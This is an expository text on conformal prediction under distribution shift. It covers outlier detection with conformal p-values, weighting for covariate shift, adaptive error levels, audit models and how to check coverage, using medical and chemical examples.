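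Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) later found the same result with medical images in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*. They used microscope images of tissue from five clinics, cut into small squares with or without tumour. They trained five networks on images from three of the clinics, calibrated APS on 1,000 images from the same source, and repeated the calibration with ten different samples. Accuracy on images from these clinics was 97.6%, and coverage was on target.

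At the other two clinics, coverage fell below the target. There are only two possible labels, so a set that contains both always includes the correct one. The additional misses must therefore be sets that contain only the wrong label, or empty sets if the procedure allows them. Mehrtens and colleagues report coverage at these clinics but not how many sets of each size there were, so their results don't show whether the share of two-label sets rose. A rise would have warned users that something had changed.

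Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage. The test images came from the same two clinics, so the result doesn't show whether coverage would hold at a sixth clinic. Recalibrating also requires images labeled by a pathologist, which nobody has collected when a new clinic's first patients arrive.

A further experiment left the images unaltered and changed only the proportions of tumour and healthy tissue, and coverage again missed the target. No image was unfamiliar, so neither an empty set nor a distance to the training data could have given a warning.

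Their skin images show how this can happen. The collection covers seven conditions, and the network was right on 78% of the pictures. Overall coverage was on target, but coverage was above target for ordinary moles and below target for every other condition, including melanoma, the most dangerous. Overall coverage would therefore fall at a specialist clinic that sees fewer moles and more of the other conditions, as it did in the earlier example when more patients were teenagers.

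Set size gave some guidance on the skin images, since sets with a single label contained the true label more often than the target required. But Mehrtens and colleagues object to accepting only single-label predictions, a practice they find in several medical papers, including the prostate study by Olsson and colleagues. Coverage doesn't control how often single-label predictions are right. They give the extreme case of a method with 90% coverage that returns both labels for 90% of patients and a wrong single label for the other 10%.

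They recommend choosing a cut-off for the top probability instead, so that the predictions above it reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. On the tissue images, the guaranteed accuracy with 1,000 calibration cases stopped rising once the procedure had rejected about 40% of the images, while 10,000 cases allowed higher accuracies. This procedure gives users of single labels the information they need, but it also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Because it uses the same top probability, it would accept the patient with a laboratory value of 12.

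## Adding a separate test for atypical inputs

The patient with a laboratory value of 12 passes any check that uses only class probabilities, but comparing her value with those of earlier patients would show that it is unlike any of theirs. This comparison needs neither a diagnosis nor a prediction, so a clinic can run it alongside any model and use conformal ranking to set the cut-off for flagging a patient as atypical.

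### Ranking the input

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study this procedure:

1. Divide a collection of ordinary inputs at random into a training set and a calibration set of n inputs.
2. Use the training set to build a score for how unusual an input is, such as its distance to the nearest training inputs.
3. Compute the score of every calibration input.
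4. For a new input, count the calibration inputs that are at least as unusual, and compute p = (1 + count) ÷ (n + 1).
5. Flag the input if p is at most a chosen level, such as 0.05.

With 999 calibration patients, a new patient who is more unusual than all but four of them has a p-value of 5/1,000, or 0.005. If none of them is as unusual as the new patient, the p-value is 0.001, the smallest possible with 999 calibration patients.

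As in split conformal prediction, an ordinary new patient is equally likely to take any rank, so the chance of flagging her by mistake is at most 5%. The ranking uses no outcomes, so the clinic can calibrate on the records of patients whose response to the drug nobody measured, and it may have many more of those. But the records have to come from ordinary patients. If 1% of them belong to teenagers, the teenagers' records take the top ranks, and a new teenager will typically have a p-value of about 0.005. The clinic would then flag her at a level of 0.05 but not at 0.002.

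The number of outliers the procedure catches depends on the score and is not guaranteed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) lists candidate scores for neural networks, including the distance to the nearest training case in the network's internal representation and the top class probability. Both would have a 5% false-alarm rate after calibration. But the top class probability would rank the patient with a value of 12 among the most ordinary patients.

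### False alarms among 10,000 inputs

Suppose 10,000 patients arrive and 1% of them, 100 people, are outliers. A test at level 0.05 that catches 80% of outliers flags 80 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 ordinary patients, or 495 people. Only about 14% of the 575 flagged patients are outliers.

| Share of outliers | Outliers caught | False alarms | Flags | Share of flags that are outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
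| 10% | 800 | 450 | 1,250 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 575 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 508 | 1.6% |

The test is the same in every row, but when outliers are rare, nearly all the flags come from the much larger group of ordinary patients. A reviewer who finds six false alarms for each real one may soon stop looking closely.

Lowering the significance level to 0.002 would reduce the false alarms to about 20 among the 9,900 ordinary patients. If the test still caught 80 outliers, 80% of its flags would be correct. It would probably catch fewer, because an outlier would have to be more unusual than 99.8% of the calibration patients to be flagged.

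The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure chooses the level from the data. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most r × 0.2 ÷ m, and flags the r inputs with the smallest p-values. On average, at most 20% of the flags are false alarms. With 10,000 patients and 100 flags, the cut-off is 100 × 0.2 ÷ 10,000 = 0.002, the level from the last example. A lone outlier would need a p-value of at most 0.00002, which is impossible with fewer than 49,999 calibration cases. The procedure therefore works better when there are many outliers than when there is only one.

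Bates and colleagues tried it on seven public data sets, with test sets in which 10% of the inputs were outliers. The score came from an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats an input as unusual if few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. They aimed for at most 20% false alarms among the flags. These are the average shares of outliers caught, with the ordinary p-values and with a stricter kind explained below:

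| Data set | Ordinary p-values | Stricter p-values |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 98% | 98% |
| KDDCup99 (network intrusions) | 75% | 68% |
| Credit card fraud | 68% | 61% |
| Digits | 42% | 10% |
| Mammography | 18% | 6% |
| Cover | 1% | 1% |
| ALOI | 0% | 0% |

The average false alarm rate stayed near or below the 20% limit in every case, so a user who checked only that rate could not distinguish the test that caught nearly all the atypical inputs from the one that caught none.

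### Many inputs, one calibration set

All 10,000 p-values come from the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain few slightly odd patients, every new patient looks a little more unusual than she should, and there are more false alarms. With 1,000 calibration patients and a level of 0.05, this chance variation alone shifts the number of false alarms by about 70 in either direction. A total of 575 flags is therefore weak evidence of any outliers. Ordinary patients alone would produce 500 flags on average and could easily produce 575.

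The shared error matters most when the p-values are combined to test a whole batch. Fisher's test, a standard method, sums their logarithms to decide whether the batch contains any outliers, and it assumes the p-values are independent. Bates and colleagues prove that with n calibration cases, the correlation between any two conformal p-values is 1/(n + 2), or about 0.001 for 1,000 cases. The correlation is small, but the errors are all in the same direction, so they accumulate in the sum. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 20% overall, and about 72% or higher for one calibration set in ten.

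They give a correction for large samples, which in the three-to-one case means halving the distance between Fisher's sum and its expected value before comparing the sum with the usual cut-off. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs no correction, because its guarantee still holds under this kind of dependence.

But that guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, and the clinic has only one. In the experiments above, one calibration set in ten gave 29% false alarms or more on the mammography data. The stricter method addresses this by raising every p-value slightly. With 1,000 calibration cases, one version turns 0.025 into 0.038. The raised p-values are valid for at least 90% of calibration sets, whatever the user does with them next. On the digits, they missed three quarters of the outliers that the ordinary p-values had caught.

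### An unusual input and a wrong prediction

The test only shows that a patient is unusual. The model can still predict well for an unusual patient, as it would at an input of 40 if the straight line continues, and it can predict badly for an ordinary one.

Jeliazkova and colleagues explain that a molecule may closely resemble the training molecules and still get a bad prediction. This can happen because the training data were noisy, the model overfitted them, or there is an "activity cliff", where a small change in structure causes a large change in effect. Conversely, a molecule with a new structure may get a good prediction if the model has captured the mechanism behind the effect.

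A flag for atypical inputs can miss most of a model's errors. Suppose the model is wrong for 10% of the 9,900 ordinary patients and 40% of the 100 outliers, and the false alarms fall on ordinary patients at random. The model then makes 1,030 errors, 990 of them for ordinary patients. The 575 flagged patients account for about 82 of the 1,030 errors, or 8%. The flag catches 80% of the outliers, but it can't replace a warning about noisy or difficult cases.

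### Sets that come out empty far from the data

A single method can also give both warnings. Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, build label sets from the density of each label, meaning how common inputs like this one are among cases with that label:

1. For each label, estimate the density from training cases with that label.
2. On held-out cases with the same label, find the cut-off that 90% of them reach.
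3. For a new input, keep every label whose cut-off it reaches.

This generalizes the distance score from the two-disease example, so an input far from all the data gets an empty prediction set. Each label has its own test, so a hospital can add a diagnosis without retraining the tests for the others.

Density scores also make an empty prediction set easier to interpret. Jeliazkova and colleagues take an empty set to mean that a compound is unlike anything in the calibration set. But their score is one minus the label's probability, so an empty set can also mean that the model is undecided, as at the laboratory value of 2. Hechtlinger and colleagues object that the set should include every label when the model is undecided.

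For ImageNet, Hechtlinger and colleagues described each photograph by 2,048 numbers from a trained network and estimated a density for each of the 1,000 labels. With a 99% coverage target, the method returned empty sets for all 100 images of random noise. This was an easy test, because an ordinary network also gave noise a top probability of only about 8%. In a harder test with 11 abstract paintings by Jackson Pollock, the ordinary network assigned seven to categories such as "ant" or "spider web" with a probability above 50%, while the density method returned empty sets for all 11.

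But the coverage target for the paintings was 50%. At that level the method also left out the correct label for half of ordinary ImageNet photographs, and returned an empty set for about a quarter. A boxing photograph, for which ImageNet has no label, got an empty set only at a target of 45% or lower. These examples don't show that the method would detect such pictures at the higher targets people use.

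Density also becomes less useful as the number of variables grows. Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, show this in a simulation with ten variables. The first separates two classes, the rest are noise, and the outliers differ from class 1 only by a shift of 3 standard deviations in the second variable. The table compares density sets, sets built on class probabilities, and their own method, BCOPS, all at a 95% target:

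| Method | Outliers given an empty set | Ordinary cases given only the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 46% | 57% |
| Class probability | 20% | 94% |
| BCOPS | 84% | 95% |

The 46% is about what one would expect. With ten variables, the squared distance of an ordinary case from the centre of its class averages 10, and 5% of ordinary cases exceed 18.3. The shift raises the outliers' average by 9, to 19, so only about half of them exceed the cut-off. If the test used only the second variable, the same shift would put 85% of the outliers past the corresponding 5% cut-off.

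BCOPS comes close to that figure by using a batch of unlabeled new cases to learn which variable matters. For each class, it trains a classifier to distinguish that class's training cases from the batch. The classifier's output, calibrated within the class, determines whether the label stays in the set. If the batch contains many cases with high values of the second variable, the classifier learns that such values are common in the batch and rare in the class.

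The 84% therefore depends on having outliers to learn from, and a third of the test cases in this simulation were outliers. A single atypical patient would give the classifier almost nothing to learn from. The coverage guarantee for each known class holds however many outliers there are.

Guan and Tibshirani also trained on handwritten digits 0 to 5 and tested on 0 to 9. BCOPS again did best on the unseen digits. Density sets did worst, although they are meant to improve on class-probability sets. Guan and Tibshirani explain that the features that separate known digits from each other also helped to separate them from new ones. Whether density or class probability gives the better warning thus depends on how the outliers differ from the training data, which is unknown in advance.

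### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemists have long used rules to identify unfamiliar inputs. Cortés-Ciriano and Bender (2019), in *Concepts and Applications of Conformal Prediction in Computational Drug Discovery*, define the applicability domain as the set of molecules for which a model should give reliable predictions. The rules usually measure a molecule's distance to the training molecules or use a signal from the model, such as disagreement between the trees of a random forest. The VEGA platform's index combines similarity to the training set with checks for out-of-range properties and known problem structures.

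Many programs report only "inside" or "outside". Jeliazkova and colleagues object that the answer depends on how the programmer describes molecules and sets the thresholds, so two programs can disagree about the same compound. None of the rules gives a statistical guarantee about the true value.

According to Cortés-Ciriano and Bender, Norinder and colleagues introduced conformal prediction to this field in 2014, as an alternative to the applicability domain. The idea has a real basis, because any measure of distance can serve as the difficulty estimate in a nonconformity score, so the interval widens for distant molecules and also has a coverage guarantee. Jeliazkova and colleagues (2026) also write that conformal prediction formalises what the domain rules approximate, but they report that researchers mostly consider uncertainty estimates complementary to the domain. In *ProQSAR*, Phan,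 Phan and colleagues (2026) present software that attaches both a conformal result and a separate applicability-domain flag to every prediction.

The complementary view is stronger, because conformal coverage assumes that a new molecule is exchangeable with the calibration molecules and so can't be evidence that it is. Drug discovery routinely breaks this assumption. Cortés-Ciriano and Bender cite their own work on 25 protein targets, in which exchangeability failed when predictors trained on inactive molecules were applied to active ones, the kind a drug search is meant to find. Interval width can't fully replace the missing check either. Jeliazkova and colleagues report that it correlates strongly with VEGA's index, but some compounds with a low index still got narrow intervals.

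Conformal ranking can, however, replace the arbitrary threshold. A chemist can rank a new compound's index among those of calibration compounds and treat the compound as outside the domain if it falls in the lowest 5%. This rule has a known false-alarm rate of about 5%, so two programs with different indices at least reject ordinary compounds equally often.

### Neighbour distance and label disagreement

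Shahbazi and Asudeh's distrust measures use the training data and ignore the model. For a new case, they find the k nearest training cases and measure how large a neighbourhood is needed to include them and how much their labels or outcomes disagree. A large neighbourhood means that the data hardly represent the case. The measures convert both quantities into probabilities, learned from the same data set, and combine them into a distrust value.

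Showing both components of the distrust value is useful. Their example is a judge who uses a predicted risk to decide on bail. If the distrust value is high because the data include few similar defendants, the judge can give that as a reason for setting the prediction aside. If there are many similar defendants but they behaved differently from one another, more data of the same kind wouldn't settle the question.

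In their experiments, models made more errors where distrust was higher, across several kinds of model and for both numerical and label predictions. The distrust values are computed from the data alone, so they give the same warning for every model trained on those data. This is convenient for someone publishing a data set, but a model that extrapolates correctly is distrusted as much as one that doesn't. The values also have no guaranteed false-alarm rate, though a user could add one by ranking each new value among those of calibration cases.

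Shahbazi and Asudeh also train regression models to estimate these quantities, so that a user doesn't need the original data. This would be useful for a hospital that can't share its records, but the estimate for an unusual patient is then itself a model's prediction. If the regression model learned only from ordinary cases, it might predict a normal neighbourhood for a patient who has no close neighbours in the data. Shahbazi and Asudeh recommend using their measures alongside other methods.

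### Using both flags

The interval and the outlier test answer different questions, so it makes sense to report them separately:

| | Interval narrow enough for the decision | Interval too wide |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | Use the prediction | Plan for both ends, or take another measurement |
| Flagged input | Have a person check it, and ignore the narrow width | Set the prediction aside |

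If the test flags an input that has a narrow interval, width alone would have missed it. The input of 40 in the straight-line example is one such case, with a split conformal interval from 38.2 to 41.8. If outliers are rare, most flagged patients will still be ordinary, so the follow-up check should be quick, such as looking for a typing error or asking whether the trial included anyone similar. Rejecting every flagged prediction would discard many good ones.

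Each flag adds false alarms. If the outlier test flags 5% of ordinary patients and 10% have intervals that are too wide, up to 15% of the 9,900 ordinary patients, or 1,485, need review. A clinic that can review only 500 has to choose stricter levels or accept wider intervals without review.

Withholding flagged cases also changes the group to which the coverage applies. If 90% of ordinary patients' intervals contain the outcome and the test removes 5% of these patients, all the misses could be among the rest, whose coverage would then be 89.5%. The clinic can restore the 90% by applying the test before calibration:

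1. Set the outlier cut-off with one group of calibration inputs, which need no outcomes.
2. Apply this cut-off to a second group with known outcomes, and remove the cases it flags.
3. Compute q from the remaining cases.
4. Give a new patient an interval only if she passes the same test.

The patients who pass are then exchangeable with the calibration cases that passed, so their coverage is at least 90%. This guarantee doesn't apply to the outliers that the test misses. In the example with 10,000 patients, 20 of the 9,425 without a flag are missed outliers. Even if all 20 of their intervals were wrong, coverage among the unflagged patients would fall only to about 89.8%, too small a change for an audit of the average to detect.

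## Correcting for data that differ from the calibration data

An outlier test lets a clinic set unusual patients aside, but a clinic whose new adolescent service brings in a fifth of its patients can't set them all aside. It needs intervals that reach their target coverage for the patients it now sees. Several corrections aim to provide such intervals, and each requires some knowledge of the new patients, such as how common each kind has become or how recent predictions turned out.

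### Weighting cases by how common they have become

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for a change in the mix of inputs. They give each case a weight:

w(x) = frequency of input x among the new cases ÷ its frequency among the calibration cases

If the share of teenagers rises from 2% to 20%, a teenager's weight is 10 and an adult's is 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. The procedure then follows Guan's localised method, with the new case's score again counted as infinite, but the new case gets its own weight w(x) instead of 1. The cut-off q is the score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total. Frequency-based weights don't need the level above 90% that Guan's distance-based weights needed to reach the target, because they make the calibration scores resemble a sample from the new population.

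In the earlier example with 1,000 calibration patients, the 20 teenagers had the largest errors. Without weights, q is an adult's error, and coverage at the new clinic is only 73%. With weights, the adults contribute 800 to the sum and the teenagers 200, so the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total at the 11th smallest of the teenagers' errors. The intervals then contain the outcomes of all the adults but only about half of the teenagers (11 in 21), which brings overall coverage back to about 90%. If the score is the absolute error, a teenager's interval is no wider than an adult's, even though it is much more likely to miss.

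Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA aerofoils, with a 90% target. They created the shift by resampling the test cases, so they knew the exact weights. Across 5,000 random splits, ordinary split conformal prediction had 90.2% coverage without the shift and 82.2% with it. The weighted version had 90.8% coverage with the shift.

Its coverage varied more from split to split, because cases with large weights have a strong influence on q. A common rule of thumb gives the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative:

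effective number = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

The 1,000 calibration patients count as about 377 for the clinic with 20% teenagers, and as 20 for a clinic that sees only teenagers. Guarantees for one particular calibration set can be more pessimistic. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which nearly all the weights are 0.99 but one group has a weight of about 21. Any bound that scales with the largest weight is then as loose as if the calibration set were about 21 times smaller.

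### A weight large enough to be a warning

The new case's own weight is assigned to an infinite score. Suppose there are 999 calibration cases with an average weight of 1, the new case has weight w, and the target coverage is 90%. The new case's share of the total weight is w ÷ (999 + w). If this share is more than 10%, which happens when w is above 111, the finite scores have less than 90% of the weight and the interval is the whole number line. With 99 calibration cases, the limit is 11.

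The infinite interval is a usable warning if the weight is right, because the calibration data hardly represent an input that has become more than 111 times as common. Ordinary conformal intervals are also infinite when the coverage target is too high for the number of calibration cases. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) avoids this by extrapolating from the largest calibration errors. That is useful for the paper's flood forecasts, but for a heavily weighted patient it would replace the warning with a finite interval that depends on an assumption about unobserved errors.

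The weight measures how much more common an input has become, not how rare it is. If teenagers have always made up one in a thousand patients and still do, a teenager's weight is 1, and she gets the same interval as without weights. Her doctor can't calculate the weight from her record alone, because one record doesn't show how often such patients now arrive.

### When the weights are wrong

In practice, the clinic has to estimate the weights from a large collection of new patients' records, but doesn't need their outcomes. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) credits Tibshirani and colleagues with showing that this is possible. One way is to train a classifier to distinguish new records from calibration records. If the two groups are the same size and the classifier gives a record probability p of being new, its estimated weight is p ÷ (1 − p).

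A weight above 111 therefore requires p to be above 99.1%. Suppose the calibration data include nobody under 40, and some of the new patients are teenagers. A teenager's true weight is infinite, and her interval should be too. But if the classifier never gives a probability above 99%, her weight is at most 99, and she gets a finite interval based entirely on adults' errors. Conversely, a classifier that overfits might give an ordinary patient a probability of 99.5%, which makes her weight 199 and her interval needlessly infinite.

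The coverage theorem assumes that any input from the new population could also have appeared in the calibration data, which excludes the teenager's case. Like the guarantees for chosen shifts, it also assumes that patients with the same record respond as before.

Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the weights can be based on the outcomes instead if the mix of outcomes changes but the patients with each outcome look the same as before. In the intensive-care study, half of the calibration patients had died, compared with 19.3% of the full group. A hospital with the full group's death rate would give each death in the calibration set a weight of 0.39 and each survivor a weight of 1.61.

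### How much coverage drift can cost

Often the user knows only that conditions change gradually. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, use weights between 0 and 1 that the user fixes in advance, for example by giving recent cases more weight. The new case gets a weight of 1, and the procedure is otherwise the same. They prove that

lost coverage ≤ (sum of wᵢ × dᵢ) ÷ (1 + sum of wᵢ)

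Here dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole data sequence changes if calibration case i and the new case trade places. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same data. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero, so fixed weights cause no loss of coverage. Weights estimated for the 2019 method can lower coverage even if nothing has shifted.

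For independent cases, dᵢ is at most 2D − D², where D is the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. Suppose D is 0.001 for the most recent case, 0.002 for the one before it, and so on up to 1 for the oldest of 1,000. The table compares equal weights with weights that shrink by a constant factor with each earlier case.

| Weights | Sum of weights | Effective number of cases | Largest possible loss | Coverage at a 90% target |
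|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 67 points | At least 23% |
| Factor 0.99 | 99 | 199 | 18 points | At least 72% |
| Factor 0.95 | 19 | 39 | 4 points | At least 86% |

Discounting old cases faster improves the guarantee but leaves a smaller effective sample for determining q. With a discount factor of 0.9, the weights of the old cases add up to just under 9, so every 90% interval is infinite.

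The actual loss of coverage may be much smaller than these worst cases. Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter bound that compares only the model's errors, so drift in variables the model ignores doesn't increase it. On Australian electricity-use data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long period, while that of their weighted method stayed close to it.

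A user can't turn the bound into a warning, because the distances are unknown. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) adds that if the weights depend on the data, the bound requires distances that can't be computed from a single data stream. For a patient from a population that doesn't overlap with the calibration data, every dᵢ is 1, and the bound allows a coverage of zero.

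### Adjusting the error level after each outcome

If outcomes arrive soon after the predictions, the method can correct itself. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, update the error level after every prediction:

new level = old level + γ × (α − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the last interval missed the outcome and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a step size the user chooses. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level from 10% to 9.1%, which makes the next interval wider. A hit raises the level by 0.1 percentage points, so nine hits cancel one miss.

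Adjusting the level this way keeps the long-run share of misses close to α without any assumption about the data. If the level falls below 0, the interval is infinite and can't miss, so the level rises again. If it goes above 1, the interval is empty and always misses, so the level falls. After T predictions, the level has moved by γ × (αT − number of misses). Since the level stays between about 0 and 1, the share of misses can differ from α by at most about 1 ÷ (γT). With γ = 0.01, this limit is about one percentage point after 10,000 predictions.

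But the update doesn't use the new patient's record. Like split conformal prediction, the method can meet its coverage target even if its intervals miss the true value for every teenager, when teenagers are only 2% of the patients. Each of these misses widens the interval for the next patient, who is almost always an adult.

The method does react if the clinic starts to see only teenagers. If every interval misses the true value, the level drops below zero after 12 patients, and the 13th gets an infinite interval, which is a clear warning but a late one. If the clinic measures the drug's effect only after six weeks, many more patients will get wrong intervals before the warning.

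Controlling coverage over shorter periods is harder. A 2021 result by Gibbs and Candès assumed that the size of the shift is known, that the data depend on an unseen state in a particular way (a hidden Markov model), and that the prediction model is not refitted. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), drops these assumptions as unrealistic and adapts to changes in the size of the shift. Its bounds still apply to periods of time, not to individual patients.

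### Training a model to predict the classifier's mistakes

Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, assume that the user has a small set of labelled cases from the new population. They leave the existing classifier unchanged and train a second model, the audit model, to predict when it will be wrong:

1. Divide the new labelled cases at random into two halves.
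2. Run the classifier on the first half and mark each of its answers right or wrong.
3. Train the audit model on these marks to estimate r(x), the probability that the classifier is right at input x.
4. Use r(x) to adjust the prediction sets, and calibrate them on the second half.

In their experiments the audit model was a random forest whose inputs included the classifier's top probability, its internal representation of the image, the distance to the original training images and an outlier score. Class probabilities and distances each miss some unfamiliar inputs, and the audit model weights each signal according to the classifier's mistakes.

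One version of the method rebuilds the class probabilities. If the classifier's answer is "tumour" and r(x) is 0.6, "tumour" gets 0.6 and "healthy" gets 0.4. With more than two labels, the method divides the remaining 0.4 among the other labels according to the mistakes the classifier made in the first half. It then forms prediction sets with APS, which adds up sorted probabilities. This version guarantees only average coverage.

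Another version keeps the classifier's probabilities but requires 90% coverage on both sides of several cut-offs for r(x), from 0.5 to 0.9. It uses the method for overlapping groups by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès. The guarantee applies to inputs that the audit model rates as unreliable, which may not be the ones that really are. Zhou and colleagues prove that the guarantee for the truly unreliable inputs falls by at most

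(1 + α) × share of inputs on the wrong side of the cut-off ÷ share of truly unreliable inputs

If 5% of inputs are truly unreliable and the audit model misclassifies 2% of all inputs, the guarantee can fall by 44 percentage points.

They tested the method on two mixtures of 90% familiar and 10% shifted images. The first used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. They trained the classifier to recognise tumours in images from one hospital, and the shifted images came from another. The second used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and the shifted images had a severe change of contrast. In both tests, the calibration cases came from the same mixture as the test cases.

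To measure how reliable the classifier was on each test image, Zhou and colleagues found the 50 most similar images in a separate set of 5,000 and counted how many of them it labeled correctly. In the table, the least reliable images are those with at most a third correct. The target is 90%, with 2,000 labelled cases:

| Images | Sets based on | Coverage, all images | Coverage, least reliable | Average labels, all images | Average labels, least reliable |
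|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue | Original classifier | 90% | 24% | 1.04 | 1.13 |
| Tissue | Retrained classifier | 90% | 91% | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Tissue | Audit, rebuilt probabilities | 90% | 90% | 1.03 | 1.32 |
| Tissue | Audit, groups | 90% | 88% | 1.06 | 1.86 |
| Pictures | Original classifier | 90% | 46% | 1.93 | 3.55 |
| Pictures | Retrained classifier | 90% | 81% | 5.59 | 6.70 |
| Pictures | Audit, rebuilt probabilities | 90% | 89% | 3.53 | 8.28 |
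| Pictures | Audit, groups | 90% | 80% | 2.70 | 7.33 |

The original classifier's sets met the 90% coverage target overall but contained the true label for only 24% of the least reliable tissue images. Only two labels were possible and the sets for these images averaged 1.13 labels, so at least 64% of the images must have received a single wrong label. The coverage figures also imply that they made up at most about 3% of the total, so they barely affected overall coverage. On the pictures, the original sets grew from an average of 1.5 labels for the most reliable images to 3.5 for the least reliable, but still missed the true label for more than half of the latter.

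The original prediction sets had lower coverage of the least reliable tissue images when fewer of the images were shifted ones from the other hospital. With 500 labelled cases, this coverage was 49% when 40% of all images came from that hospital, and 20% when 10% did.

Both audit versions greatly improved coverage of these images. The classifier was right on only about 14% of the least reliable tissue images, so an audit model that recognises such images gives the higher probability to the other label. The version that rebuilds the probabilities therefore often corrected the label without warning the user. The group version warned the user by returning both labels for at least 86% of these images.

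Zhou and colleagues describe the audited sets as compact. This is fair for the tissue images, but on the pictures the rebuilt probabilities raised the average set size from 1.9 labels to 3.5. Retraining the classifier worked about as well as the audit on tissue but much worse on the pictures, where the resulting sets contained more than five of the ten labels on average.

Zhou and colleagues say the main limitation is the quality of the audit model, especially when few cases are labelled. With 500 cases instead of 2,000, coverage of the least reliable tissue images was 79% using rebuilt probabilities and 84% using groups. The audit model was also trained on labelled images from the second hospital. An image from a third hospital could be unlike anything in either model's training data, and r(x) would then be an extrapolation too.

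### Repairing a few corrupted entries

Sometimes the patient is ordinary but part of her record is wrong, for example because a nurse typed a heart rate of 800 instead of 80. Peng, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction with Cellwise Outliers*, handle such records in four steps:

1. Run a detector that marks suspicious entries in the new record, such as values more than three standard deviations from the average.
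2. Replace the marked entries with estimates, such as the average in the training data.
3. In every calibration record, replace the same entries, along with any others that the detector marks there.
4. Compute the calibration errors from the altered records, and use them to set q.

Step 3 makes the calibration errors comparable to the error for the new patient. The model has to predict her outcome without her heart rate, so the calibration errors should also come from predictions made without heart rate. If the model relies on heart rate, these errors are larger and the interval is wider.

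Coverage can fall below the target if the detector marks too many correct entries. A variant that alters the new record separately for each calibration case guarantees coverage of at least 1 − 2α, or 80% for a 90% target. Both guarantees require the detector to find every corrupted entry. Peng and colleagues prove that if it misses one, no interval of the form prediction ± q can guarantee coverage for every model and every kind of corruption without becoming arbitrarily long in some cases.

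In simulations with 15 variables and a 10% chance of corruption for each entry, both versions had about 90% coverage. Their intervals were almost as short as those of a method that knew which entries were corrupted. Ordinary conformal prediction and the weighted method with estimated weights both fell short of the target coverage. When the chance of corruption was 20%, the weighted method's intervals were infinite. In one test, coverage stayed between 89% and 91% across the detector's settings, although the detector missed 1.3% of the corrupted entries at the strictest setting and 79% of the entries it marked at the loosest were correct.

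The method treats every extreme value as an error. If the trial's patients have an average age of 60 with a standard deviation of 10, the detector would mark an age of 17, which is more than four standard deviations below the average, and the method would replace it with 60. The 17-year-old would then get an interval for an adult of unknown age, so someone should check whether a marked value is real before the method replaces it.

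## Checking the warning before relying on it

Intervals, flags and corrections can all fail without visible signs. A clinic can test them by running the finished system on patients whose outcomes it already knows. It must not have used these patients to train the model, compute q or choose between methods. For each patient, it records the interval or set, whether this contained the outcome, the size of the model's error, and whether the system raised a flag. The rest of the audit is sorting and counting these records.

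### Overall coverage

The clinic first counts how many of the test patients' intervals contain the outcome. The share will rarely be exactly 90%, because the calibration patients and the test patients are both samples. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula for the combined variation. With 1,000 patients in each group, the standard deviation is 1.3 percentage points, so a result between about 87% and 93% is unremarkable. With 1,000 calibration patients but only 100 test patients, it is 3.1 points, and results between about 84% and 96% are unremarkable.

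If coverage is lower than that, either the software has a bug or the test patients differ from the calibration patients. To find out which, the clinic can pool the scores of both groups, split them again at random, and recompute the coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest at least 100 repetitions. Random splits make the two groups exchangeable, so the average coverage must be close to 90% if the software is correct. An average near 90% shows only that the software works. If coverage on the original split was still low, the patients differ.

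### How many cases a group needs

The audit also has to look at groups separately, and each needs enough cases. To measure a coverage of 90% to within 3 percentage points, 95 times out of 100, takes

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 384 cases

Measuring coverage to within one point takes about 3,460 cases, nine times as many as measuring it to within three points. This figure assumes that the cases are independent. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (Hagos, Suutala and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction sets on 438 images of cervical cells from only 25 slides. Images from the same slide resemble each other, so these provide less information than images from 438 different slides would.

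A group of 10 can reveal only a gross failure. If its true coverage is 90%, it will have ten hits 35% of the time, nine hits 39%, eight hits 19%, and seven or fewer 7%. Eight hits are therefore little evidence of a problem. Ten hits are weak evidence of good coverage, since a group with 80% coverage has ten hits about one time in ten. Six or fewer hits would be suspicious in a single group, because they occur only about 1% of the time at 90% coverage. But an audit usually examines many groups, and among ten groups of 10 with 90% coverage, there is a 52% chance that at least one has seven hits or fewer.

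So the coverage of most groups of 10 is unknown. The clinic can report the count and collect more cases, or merge the group with a similar one. *TabReliBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict from tables of data, repeatedly merges the two smallest categories until every category is large enough. But merging by size alone could put teenagers with 90-year-olds, and the average might then hide the teenagers' misses.

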